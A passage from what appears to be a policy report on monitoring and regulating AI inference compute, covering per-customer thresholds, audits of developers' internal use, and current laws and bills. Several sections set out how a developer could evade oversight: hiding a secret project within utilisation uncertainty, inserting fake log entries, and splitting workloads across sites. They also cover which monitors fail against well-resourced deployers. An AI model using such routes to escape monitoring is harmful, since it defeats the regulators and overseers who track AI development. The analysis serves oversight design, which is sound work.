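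Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program for people who defend networks. For biology, Anthropic argues that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced capabilities. It bases this on the case of two researchers who used Claude to design venoms and toxins, apparently for medical purposes. The same methods could produce poisons, and a classifier can't determine how the user intends to use the result.

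These programmes decide what kind of help a customer can get, and a provider could extend them to cover how much compute the customer uses. For example, a security firm could state during verification that it expects to use 2×10¹⁰ tokens a month, and the provider could raise an alarm only at three times that amount. The firm would avoid repeated questions, and the alarm would still go off if someone stole the firm's keys and used them heavily enough to reach that threshold.

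Verification makes an account a more attractive target. Anthropic reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group set up a fake verification page that passed a victim's details to the real one, then captured the verified session after the victim completed a genuine identity check. Hardware keys help to prevent this kind of theft, which may justify asking users for them despite the inconvenience.

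The nuisance is greatest for people without a large employer. A big security company can apply once for its whole team, while an independent researcher has to obtain the keys, submit identity documents and wait. Someone working on an unpublished vulnerability may also have to describe it to a company that sells competing security tools. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that joining the programme won't suit everyone. OpenAI hopes very few users will need to join and plans to replace most checks on accounts with checks on individual requests.

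Legitimate researchers are especially likely to trigger an alarm that combines volume and content. The attack on HAWK would have set off both a volume alarm and a strict content filter, but it exposed a weakness in the scheme before anyone relied on it. If the researcher had been an outside customer, a two-week review would have lasted more than five times as long as the 60 hours of work.

Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of states it considers adversaries and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A list of heavy users would presumably contain an even larger share of harmless work, because it includes customers nobody suspects.

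### Would content monitoring alone do better?

Content monitoring probably works better than a compute threshold for most of the misuse described here. It can stop a dangerous request before the model answers, however many requests the user has sent. Even a single request can be dangerous, as the chikungunya case shows. Content monitoring also leaves heavy users alone if their requests are harmless.

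In the invented example, the classifier alone looks much worse than the combination because it wrongly flags 10,000 customers. To match the combination's 24%, it would have to flag only one harmless customer in 80,000. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the two kinds of false alarm do different amounts of harm. A customer who has one request blocked can rephrase it or do that step by hand, while a customer under investigation may have to reveal a confidential project. It could be reasonable to wrongly block requests from 10,000 customers to avoid wrongly investigating 996.

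Classifiers that judge one request at a time can miss harmful work that a user has divided into harmless-looking pieces. An Iranian developer of surveillance software tried ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. Anthropic admits that its safeguards did less well when the developer split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. A provider can respond by judging all of an account's content together, which doesn't require a compute threshold.

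Anthropic thinks that classifiers are not enough for advanced biology. It wants to combine them with information about accounts and institutions, and to retain enough data to investigate misuse. This list doesn't include the amount of compute used. Leaving it out makes sense for biology, where an hour of help can matter, but we can infer little from the omission about searches for software flaws or weaknesses in encryption, where more inference clearly helps.

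Compute records are more clearly useful when the provider can't examine content. The chikungunya platform used a service that retained no data, partly to hide what its users were doing. Such a provider still has token counts or machine-hours, which could help an investigator who already has a suspect, as cash reports do in banking.

Where content is available, compute could help staff decide which accounts to review first. Suppose the classifier has flagged 10,000 customers and the staff can examine 100. Starting with the heaviest users makes sense if the suspected misuse is a long search for vulnerabilities, but it would put the smallpox-related grant application far down the list if that customer had their own account.

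Providers could test this with records they probably already have. Anthropic could count how many of the 832 accounts in Guru and colleagues' study would have passed various usage thresholds before it banned them, and how many accounts in good standing would have passed the same thresholds. Publishing both counts would replace the invented catch rates and false-alarm rates with measured ones, at least for the misuse Anthropic has found.

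## Can a regulator check the figures, and do they cover the companies' own use?

Per-user thresholds apply to customers, but some of the heaviest users of AI models are the companies that build them. Anthropic's staff ran the attack on HAWK, and OpenAI gave about 4,000 mathematics problems to a model it hadn't released. A threshold applied only to customer accounts would have missed both projects.

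An AI company's internal use of its models deserves attention even if nobody there has bad intentions. The company can run its strongest models before customers get them, at cost and with whatever safeguards it chooses, and it can use them to build stronger models. A regulator would have to rely on the company's own figures for this use, so it matters whether anyone else can check them.

### How much compute do companies keep for themselves?

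Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' report on the company's stock-market prospectus, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of this went to research and development, according to Downing's article on the same filing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving customers took an estimated share of less than a third, or under $3 billion.

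The customers' share may have been larger in 2025. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion that year on compute for research and $2.7 billion, or 40% of the total, on inference for customers. The figures for the two years come from different kinds of accounts, so the real change could be smaller. Total spending is growing quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

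Companies use research compute for much more than training the models they release. Epoch AI found that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute, compared with 12.3% and 22.6% at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, so about $4.5 billion went to other work, such as experiments and generating training data. None of these figures shows how much compute went to running finished models, which a regulator interested in inference would need to know.

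Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, in its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products. Anthropic also said that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In September, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings for that estimate. It measures who led the work rather than how many tokens the work took, so the company's research agents could use twice as many tokens without changing the figure.

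Anthropic intends to go further. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as building its business plan around "closing the loop", or having AI systems improve AI systems. Anthropic says in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

### Inference that trains the next model

Ord describes how a company could turn inference into a permanently better model by repeating two steps:

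1. Amplify: run the current model with a lot of extra inference compute, so that it gives better answers than usual.
2. Distil: train a new model to give those better answers directly, without the extra compute.

Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. Its neural network looked at a board and estimated which moves a skilled player would choose and who was likely to win. The program amplified the network by calling it thousands of times while searching through possible moves and replies. After 25,000 games against itself at this higher level, the program trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. Ord calculates that it went through about 1,160 such rounds in 40 days.

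The finished program was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. The network had started with no knowledge of the game, but even without any search it reached 3,055, the level of a professional. The inference that DeepMind used in training had produced a network that needed less inference to play well.

With a language model, the first step could take far more compute than the second. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 100 attempts at each of ten million problems, using 20,000 tokens per attempt, and the company trains a new model of the same size on the best attempt at each problem. The attempts take 2×10¹³ tokens and 4×10²⁴ FLOP, while training on the best ones takes 1.2×10²³ FLOP, about 3% as much. Three such rounds would use more than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Each round would use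 2,000 times as many tokens as the heavy user in the earlier examples, who used 10¹⁰, and none of this use would appear under a customer account. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company should count this inference as training compute, but an outsider has no simple way to tell whether it did.

Ord isn't sure the loop works for language models. The gains might level off after a few rounds, or each round might take too long or need a larger model. The loop might also work only in fields such as mathematics and programming. As of October 2025, he had not seen any company use it successfully on a language model.

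If it does work, a company could greatly improve its best model without anyone outside knowing, because neither step requires a release. Ordinary research use can have a similar effect, because if agents find a better training method, the next model improves even if none of their writing goes into its training data. Outsiders would probably notice only when the company released the model, and any legal duty that begins at release would start too late.

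Treating the company as one more user wouldn't help much, because a large AI company would every month exceed any threshold meant for customers. Dividing internal inference by project, model and purpose would be more useful, with separate totals for generating training data, writing code, running research agents and testing safety. But the company would have to label the projects itself, and it could label them wrongly.

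### Does the compute add up?

A company's chips can do only so much computation in a month. This allows a check similar to the balance that inspectors draw up for plutonium:

chips × time × peak speed × utilisation = training + customer inference + internal inference

The company reports the three amounts on the right. If the inspector knows everything on the left, an unreported project appears as a difference between the two sides.

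Suppose a company has a million chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At full speed, they could perform 2.6×10²⁷ FLOP in 30 days. They actually run at 20% of that speed and perform 5.2×10²⁶. The company reports these amounts:

| Use | Reported FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training and experiments | 1.9×10²⁶ |
| Customer inference (10¹⁵ tokens) | 2.0×10²⁶ |
| Internal inference | 0.5×10²⁶ |
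| Total | 4.4×10²⁶ |

The missing 0.8×10²⁶ FLOP went to a secret project. But the inspector doesn't know the true utilisation, and the reported total would be correct if the chips had run at 17% instead of 20%. A utilisation of 17% would not look suspicious, because Epoch AI's estimates of training runs assumed 15% to 35% for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

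An error of three percentage points therefore hides about 8×10²⁵ FLOP, eight times the EU's training threshold. If the company used that compute for inference on a model with 100 billion active parameters, it could process 4×10¹⁴ tokens, 40% as many as all its customers combined. A project of 10¹⁰ tokens, roughly the size of the HAWK attack at the example's prices, would be 40,000 times smaller than the error, so a regulator would not notice it.

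The inspector can do better by accounting for chip-hours. A million chips provide 720 million chip-hours in 30 days, and the company has to assign each hour to a job or report it as idle. Utilisation no longer affects the total, but it still affects how many hours each job should have needed. Suppose 309,000 chips served the customers' 10¹⁵ tokens at 25% utilisation. If the company claims the chips ran at only 20%, it can say customers needed 386,000 chips and use the extra 77,000 for something else. At 20% utilisation, those 77,000 chips would perform 4×10²⁵ FLOP in the month.

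A company's claim about its utilisation is hard to disprove, because utilisation depends on how many requests the company processes together, and traffic changes all the time. An inspector could replay a sample of traffic on a few machines and measure how many tokens they process per hour. This would narrow the range of believable claims if the sample resembled the rest of the traffic.

Companies also move chips between customers and their own work. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). If the busiest hour has twice the traffic of the quietest and the average is midway between them, a company with just enough chips for the busiest hour has a quarter of them free on average. An inspector therefore has to keep watching machines even after labeling them as serving customers.

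Outsiders may not even know how many chips a company has. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The range is wide because Google also uses its chips for cloud customers and other AI products, and outsiders can't see how it divides them. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the power capacity the company had disclosed.

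Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run other developers' models for customers on their own machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether to count those chips as the developer's capacity, because the developer may be unable to reassign them to research. An inspector would have to count both the chips and the customers' tokens they serve, or neither. Counting only the tokens would make the developer's own chips appear to have less time for internal work than they had.

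A regulator with legal powers could demand a full inventory of chips instead of an estimate. If a company rents its chips, the cloud provider's bills are an independent source for the count. Google runs its models on its own chips, so a regulator would have to rely more on Google's records.

### What can an audit of the logs find?

Customer inference is the easiest part to audit because the customer also has a record of it. An auditor can compare a provider's logs with its invoices and ask some customers whether the amounts are right. This works less well for free users and subscribers who pay a flat fee. Internal use has no outside buyer with a matching invoice.

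A company that wanted to hide a project could add invented customer requests to the logs. To find them, an auditor can choose logged requests at random and run them again. If 1% of the entries are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. An invented answer probably won't match the model's output when the auditor reruns the request. A copy of a genuine request would match, so the auditor must also check for duplicates.

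Repeating a request doesn't always give the same answer. Models choose words partly at random, and even if the auditor uses the same random numbers, tiny rounding differences between chips can change a word. The comparison has to allow for these differences, and it will still sometimes reject an honest entry. If that happens once in 1,000 requests, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The auditor would need either to investigate each mismatch or to take a much larger sample and look for a mismatch rate well above 0.1%.

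Sampling the log also can't reveal work that the company left out of it. To find that work, the auditor has to choose a random chip and a random moment, find out what the chip was doing, and look for that job in the log. In the example, the secret project took 15% of all computation. If it took the same share of chip time, about 20 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding it. A project of 10¹⁰ tokens on the same model would take only four millionths of the computation, and the auditor would need almost 800,000 checks for the same chance. Random inspection therefore works well for finding a very large internal project but is impractical for finding one like the HAWK attack.

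The company must also be unable to lie about what the chip was doing. Existing records don't guarantee this. Ansari notes that providers' location data show which region received a request and where the provider routed it, but not which physical chip ran it.

Outside evaluators embedded in the company could help check the figures. Anthropic has committed to having them, according to Mowshowitz. If they had access to the software that assigns chips to jobs, they could run random checks themselves and ask staff about anything odd.

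### Proof of what ran

Special hardware can make a chip's record harder to falsify by providing a trusted execution environment, a protected area where a program can run without the machine's owner being able to read or alter it. To prove what is running there, the hardware produces an attestation, which is a short fingerprint of the program and model, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved program. If the approved program also counted tokens, the company couldn't quietly change the count. The inspector wouldn't have to read any prompts, which partly answers the privacy objection.

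Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support such protection, and Google rents out machines that have it. But none of the four services Ansari examined offers it for requests to its models. Ansari thinks the obstacle is the companies' product decisions, not missing technology, and expects the companies could adapt the existing technology within two or three years.

In a stronger version, each answer would carry a certificate tying it to the prompt, the model and the protected environment. No provider offers this yet. Anthropic and Google do sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning, so that they can recognise it and detect tampering when a customer sends it back in a later request. The signature doesn't prove to a regulator how much computation took place.

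Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware. In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the company first commits to a model by publishing a value that it can't later match to different parameters. For each answer, the company then produces a proof that this model computed the answer from the prompt. The inspector can check the proof without seeing the parameters or the prompt.

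Researchers have demonstrated such proofs for small models. Ansari says the extra time and computation are still orders of magnitude too high for commercial use with the largest models. Researchers have tried to reduce both by proving only selected parts of a computation or by combining proofs with trusted hardware.

Proving only a sample of the answers could also reduce the extra compute. If a proof took 1,000 times as much compute as the answer itself (an invented figure), proving one answer in 10,000 would add 10% to the total. The inspector would have to choose the sample after the company had committed to all the answers. Otherwise, the company could be honest only about the answers it knew it would have to prove.

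Attestations and proofs can confirm that a job on the company's list ran as described, but they can't show that no other job ran. A company could run a secret project on chips outside the scheme. The inspector would still need a complete inventory of the company's chips and a way to know that every chip on it took part.

### Can inspectors recognise the work from outside?

Power use and network traffic are harder to fake than log entries. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step and regularly exchange data, which often produces a repeating pattern in both. Customer inference varies with demand over the day, and groups of chips can work independently, so an inspector might be able to tell the two apart.

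Newer methods make large AI workloads harder to detect. As Ansari points out, developers can spread training over many sites that communicate very little, so that each site looks like ordinary computing. They can also split inference across sites. Models that use only a few of their sub-networks for each token exchange less data, which weakens the pattern a large inference cluster would produce.

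Even a perfect distinction between training and inference wouldn't identify internal use. A model does the same arithmetic whether it is writing training data or answering customers, and it may do both on the same chips. A power meter can't show who receives the output. Work that continues steadily through the night might suggest internal use, but customers also run agents at night.

Ansari suggests also classifying work by recording which sub-networks a model uses for each request, because the pattern differs between tasks such as writing code, recalling facts and long reasoning. Models of this type generate the data whenever they run, but none of the providers gives customers access to it. A regulator could use such records to check the labels on internal projects. If the company said that a project translated documents but the pattern looked like programming, the regulator could ask why.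 The records would again come from the company, though, and they wouldn't show whether Claude was writing code for a customer or for Anthropic.

### How ready are the checks?

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing inference on a four-step scale. Six monitor what happens, seven verify that the records are true, and seven enforce limits.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
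|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology | 15, including token counts, account identity, rate limits and content filters |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of further work | Attestation by trusted hardware; classification by sub-network |
| Requires R&D | Important parts are missing; perhaps five to ten years | Zero-knowledge proofs; certificates for each answer |
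| Speculative | Only an academic idea | Power and cost monitoring for each request |

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms are rated deployable, but they include few of the tools a regulator would need to check a company's totals. Four of the seven verification mechanisms are deployable: signatures on reasoning and tool use, reports of capability tests, records of the sources behind an answer, and access to a model's written reasoning. None of these shows how much compute a company used. The three that could prove what ran on a machine all have lower ratings.

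Ansari also assesses which adversaries each mechanism can stop, based on their resources and whether they are the model's developer, the deployer who runs it, a user, or someone who retrains it. The next table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms Ansari considers adequate against users and deployers.

| Adversary's resources | Against a user | Against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
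| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| State-level | 3 | 0 |

A company that hides its own use is a deployer, so the right-hand column applies. Most of the mechanisms rely on whoever runs the platform to keep honest records and leave the controls on. A state can avoid them by running models on its own machines. Seventeen of the twenty are inadequate against a state-level deployer. The other three, attestation, signatures and rate limits, offer partial protection, but a state might be able to steal the keys that make attestations and signatures trustworthy.

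A private company is easier to govern than a state, because a court can order it to admit inspectors and fine it for lying. Still, judging by the table, a regulator who relied only on technical tools would have little protection against a determined company with substantial resources. Ansari rates only two mechanisms adequate against a deployer with medium resources. One is attestation, and its rating assumes that providers will offer it for their models, which they don't yet do.

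The ratings are mostly one person's judgement of research papers and companies' documentation, not results from tests. A second rater assessed seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. On the other two, signatures and access to reasoning, the second rater was one step more cautious. Adopting both of the second rater's scores would reduce the deployable mechanisms from fifteen to thirteen. Ansari reports an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The score falls to 0.53 under a stricter formula that gives no credit for near misses. Neither figure is precise, because they are based on only seven mechanisms.

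Ansari uses "deployable" to mean that the technology is in commercial use, which doesn't guarantee that a regulator could trust the results. For example, providers count tokens very well for billing, but a regulator who receives a total can't tell whether the company left something out.

Better checks would matter most if governments ever agreed to slow AI development. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a verifiable pause. In the most extreme future Anthropic describes, AI systems improve themselves, and only the supply of compute limits how fast. Pausing large training runs would then not be enough, because research agents could keep looking for better methods. Countries would also have to check each other's inference, including that of state-level deployers. Ansari looks to controls on the chips themselves, export controls and international agreements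 to cover those deployers. Chip inventories and random inspections could help, because a secret self-improvement programme would probably need a large share of a country's chips, so inspectors would not have to find every small project.

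## What do laws and company rules require today?

No AI law in the EU, California or New York sets a threshold on inference compute or makes a provider report a customer for using a lot of it. These laws mainly regulate the companies that develop models, and most duties depend on how much compute went into training. Some newer rules and bills cover inference, either in safety tests or in a company's own research. Providers already limit how much each customer can use, but for commercial reasons.

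### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer has to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

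Under these guidelines, inference counts toward the thresholds only when it helps to make a model. Suppose a developer uses 2×10²⁴ FLOP to generate private training data and 9×10²⁴ FLOP to train a model on it. The total is 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the model above the systemic-risk threshold. If customers later use 2×10²⁶ FLOP a month to run the model, none of that is added to the total.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The Act's criteria for this include the number of registered business users and end users, but not how much each of them uses, so a customer with 10,000 times the average consumption counts as one user.

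*The Inference Gap* uses DeepSeek-R1 to show why this matters. The model took about 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, but matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 by reasoning at length before answering.

The most specific EU text on inference is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Its documentation form has a field for the amount of computation the model needs for a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. This figure is used to estimate energy consumption, which the Act requires developers to document. Developers who don't know a model's energy consumption can estimate it from the compute used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

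This benchmark could help a regulator count a user's compute. Dividing the reported figure by 100,000 gives the compute per token, so the regulator could convert a user's tokens into FLOP without knowing how many parameters the model has. But the form doesn't include how many tokens anyone used, and authorities receive the figure only on request.

The Code's safety chapter also requires developers to use enough inference compute in their tests to avoid underestimating the model and to match what a realistic attacker could get out of it. The Code doesn't set a number of tokens. No model could complete AISI's simulated network takeover with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a developer who stopped each test at 10 million would have missed this ability. The Code also lists inference compute as one possible trigger for additional, lighter evaluations. For example, a developer could test a model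 again before letting customers run it for ten times as long.

*The Inference Gap* proposes that the Code also have developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can select for one request, and test dangerous capabilities at that budget. Signed technical specifications and detailed logs would let an auditor check the declaration. The proposal would make evaluations more realistic, but it wouldn't reveal concentrated use, because someone could send 100,000 requests without any one of them exceeding the declared maximum.

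The Act also lets the Commission request information it needs to check a developer's compliance. It might ask how concentrated a model's use is among customers, for instance if the developer's risk assessment assumed that no attacker could afford a large amount of compute. Such a request would be part of a single investigation and would not require the developer to report regularly.

The rules for internal use are less clear. Ansari cites legal research concluding that the Act applies to AI systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions. But nobody has worked out in detail what the Act's duties require for inference.

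### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at each task, so some inference presumably counts toward the total. Unlike the Commission's guidelines, the law has no rule for inference that produces training data in other ways.

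SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

These summaries cover risk, and the law doesn't require them to state how much compute the company's own agents used. A company could double that amount without mentioning it if its own assessment didn't treat the increase as important. Heavy use by a customer doesn't trigger a report either. Companies must report critical safety incidents, but a customer's misuse normally counts as one only after it has caused catastrophic harm. The law defines this as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion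 in damage, from a single incident. The attack on HAWK would have been far below this level even if a criminal had carried it out.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". The department could recommend taking inference into account, but the legislature would have to change the law.

As amended in 2026, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027. The act uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Both laws use revenue to decide which developers count as large, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as based on transparency,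 safety frameworks and incident reports.

### Know-your-customer rules

The US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud providers in January 2024. The rule would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department hadn't adopted it by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule's reporting requirement. That order had also required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The proposed identity checks were based on a separate order from 2021.

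The department would have learned little about inference even if it had adopted the proposal in full. A foreign customer who rented an eight-chip server to run an open model for a month would have had to provide identification, but the cloud provider would not have had to report what the server was doing. An American customer could have rented the same server without a check. The rule would probably not have covered someone who only bought tokens from OpenAI or Anthropic, because it applied to the rental of machines on which customers run their own software.

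China has stricter identity rules. Since January 2023, its rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images, audio and video, have required providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card. This could make it easier to add up one person's use across several services, but the rules set no threshold above which providers must report use.

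### Bills that would reach further

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major bills on frontier AI put forward by members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The main duties in the comparison concern developers and their models, and none requires reporting heavy customers.

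The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The version introduced in July 2026, which Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised, would apply to developers based on revenue, spending and whether they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), large developers would have to publish a framework that covers their decisions about internal use as well as public release. The regulator could raise the compute threshold by rule. If inference keeps increasing the usefulness of models trained with less compute, the regulator might need to lower the threshold instead, but the summary mentions no power to do that.

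The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations to test models. Approval before release cannot detect a customer who starts using a model heavily six months later, but the regulator could require tests with large token budgets as a condition of approval.

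The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The regulator could also require a company to limit how quickly its models' capabilities grow or how much it puts into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Compute for research agents is part of what goes into development, so a limit could plausibly cover inference. The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Companies would face civil penalties for violations, and states could adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

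Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, which is several generations of models at the current pace. If the bill doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to introduce it again.

Two narrower bills concern monitoring. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation track how AI systems research and develop later models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. That could include measuring the compute used for this research, but tracking capabilities doesn't necessarily require it. A U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, would require a plan for permanent oversight of advanced AI, including proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware. Such monitoring is closer to measuring compute, but the proposals would need further action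 to take effect.

Independent oversight may begin before any of these laws take effect. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up in October, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The auditors could check compute records if they get enough access.

### A cap on research compute

California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, is the bill that deals most directly with inference. From April 2027, it would limit the share of compute that very large developers may use for frontier AI research. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that this share includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The limit would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more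 than 10²⁵ FLOP. The bill leaves the percentage blank for now.

Each developer would also have to publish regular reports on how it divides its compute, what its models can do and how much they speed up its employees' work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes these reports as monthly. For a period after changing a frontier model, the developer couldn't use it to automate its own research, but could test it and sell access to it.

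Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised an organisation that co-sponsors it, but they describe several ways around it. The limits cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company may be able to run its research agents on a smaller model. The company in the earlier example reported 1.9×10²⁶ FLOP for training and experiments, 2.0×10²⁶ for customers and 0.5×10²⁶ for internal inference. If all its internal inference is research, the research share is 55%. If the company moves that inference to an exempt model and the total stays the same, the share counted as research falls to 43%. This would bring the company under a 50% cap while it did about as much research as before.

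The bill counts operations but lets each company choose how to measure them. As the calculation of missing compute showed, a small change in assumed chip utilisation can hide a very large project. Independent checks of the reports wouldn't be mandatory until October 2028, 18 months after the cap starts. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit the figures itself.

SB 27 also wouldn't detect concentrated use by customers. Lifland and colleagues point out that a start-up could do AI research with a large developer's model without adding to that developer's research share. The cap applies to one part of a company's total compute, and the bill sets no limit for any project or person.

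A companion bill, AB 1, would strengthen SB 53. According to Mowshowitz, it would add embedded evaluators, make enforcement stricter and lower the training threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. It would also treat AI systems that improve themselves as a catastrophic risk. The evaluators could perhaps check the compute reports that SB 27 requires, which would help with the weakest part of SB 27. Federal law might override both bills. A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

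Proposals for much stricter control also rely on training compute. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP, as Ruiloba Portilla explains. It would also prohibit post-training above 10²³ FLOP. These limits are far below those in current laws, but running an existing model doesn't count toward them.

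| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it measures or limits | Who reports to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Training compute, 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer to the European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Compute for a benchmark inference task | Developer to EU or national authorities, on request |
| California SB 53 | In force | Training compute, 10²⁶ operations | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services |
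| New York RAISE Act | Duties start in January 2027 | Training compute, 10²⁶ operations | Developer to the state |
| US cloud rule | Proposed in 2024 | Foreign customers' identity and large training runs | Cloud provider to the Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill | Training compute, revenue and spending | Developer to the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Results of tests before release | Developer to the Commerce Department |
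| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Test results, growth in capabilities, inputs to development | Developers and resident evaluators to the Commerce Department |
| California SB 27 | Bill | Share of compute spent on research | Developer to the public |
| MIRI agreement | Proposal | Training compute, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers, for approval of training runs |
| Budgets in business software | In use | Spending by each employee | Software to the employer |

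Only the last row involves measuring use by individuals, and no government receives the results. Caputo proposes that cloud providers report very large amounts of inference, but no law in the table requires this.

### Why companies already limit use

Providers have a limited number of chips, so they cap each customer's tokens per minute to keep one customer from slowing the service for everyone else. These rate limits still allow heavy use over a month. A customer on Anthropic's fourth tier could use 43 times the example threshold of 10¹⁰ tokens in 30 days without exceeding the limit.

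Spending tiers like OpenAI's limit the provider's losses from unpaid bills and fraud, but they give the most compute to whoever can afford it, including a well-funded attacker.

Providers check identities and keep content mainly to deal with abuse. OpenAI and AWS retain content for 30 days, so it may be gone if an investigator first hears of a project two months after it ended. But the billing records would probably still show how many tokens the account used.

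Employers who pay for their staff's AI use have the best tools for finding heavy individual users. Databricks suggests, for example, that a company could block its whole account at $50,000 a month and set a limit of $200 for each employee, with more for groups that need it. At $10 per million tokens, $200 buys 20 million tokens, or 1/500 of the threshold. The limit exists to control costs, but it would also keep a thief who stole one employee's credentials from using much more than that through the company's gateway.

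The data company Snowflake offers a similar tool that can also warn about projected spending. According to Snowflake's *Per-user quotas*, an administrator can set daily, weekly or monthly limits. If an employee has a monthly limit of 300 credits and spends nine on the first day, the software projects 270 credits for the month, which is 90% of the limit, and can send a warning at that level. It usually counts AI use within minutes.

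Projecting each user's monthly total could partly solve the timing problem with monthly thresholds. Someone who uses 10¹⁰ tokens in 60 hours reaches the monthly threshold only when the work is finished. But if they start on the first of the month, they use 4×10⁹ tokens that day, and the projected total is 1.2×10¹¹, or 12 times the threshold. The provider then has a day and a half left to intervene. If they start after 20 quiet days, the projection takes about 44 hours to reach the threshold, because it averages their use over the whole month so far. A projection based on the last 24 hours would avoid this delay, but it would also flag many customers who run one large job and then stop.

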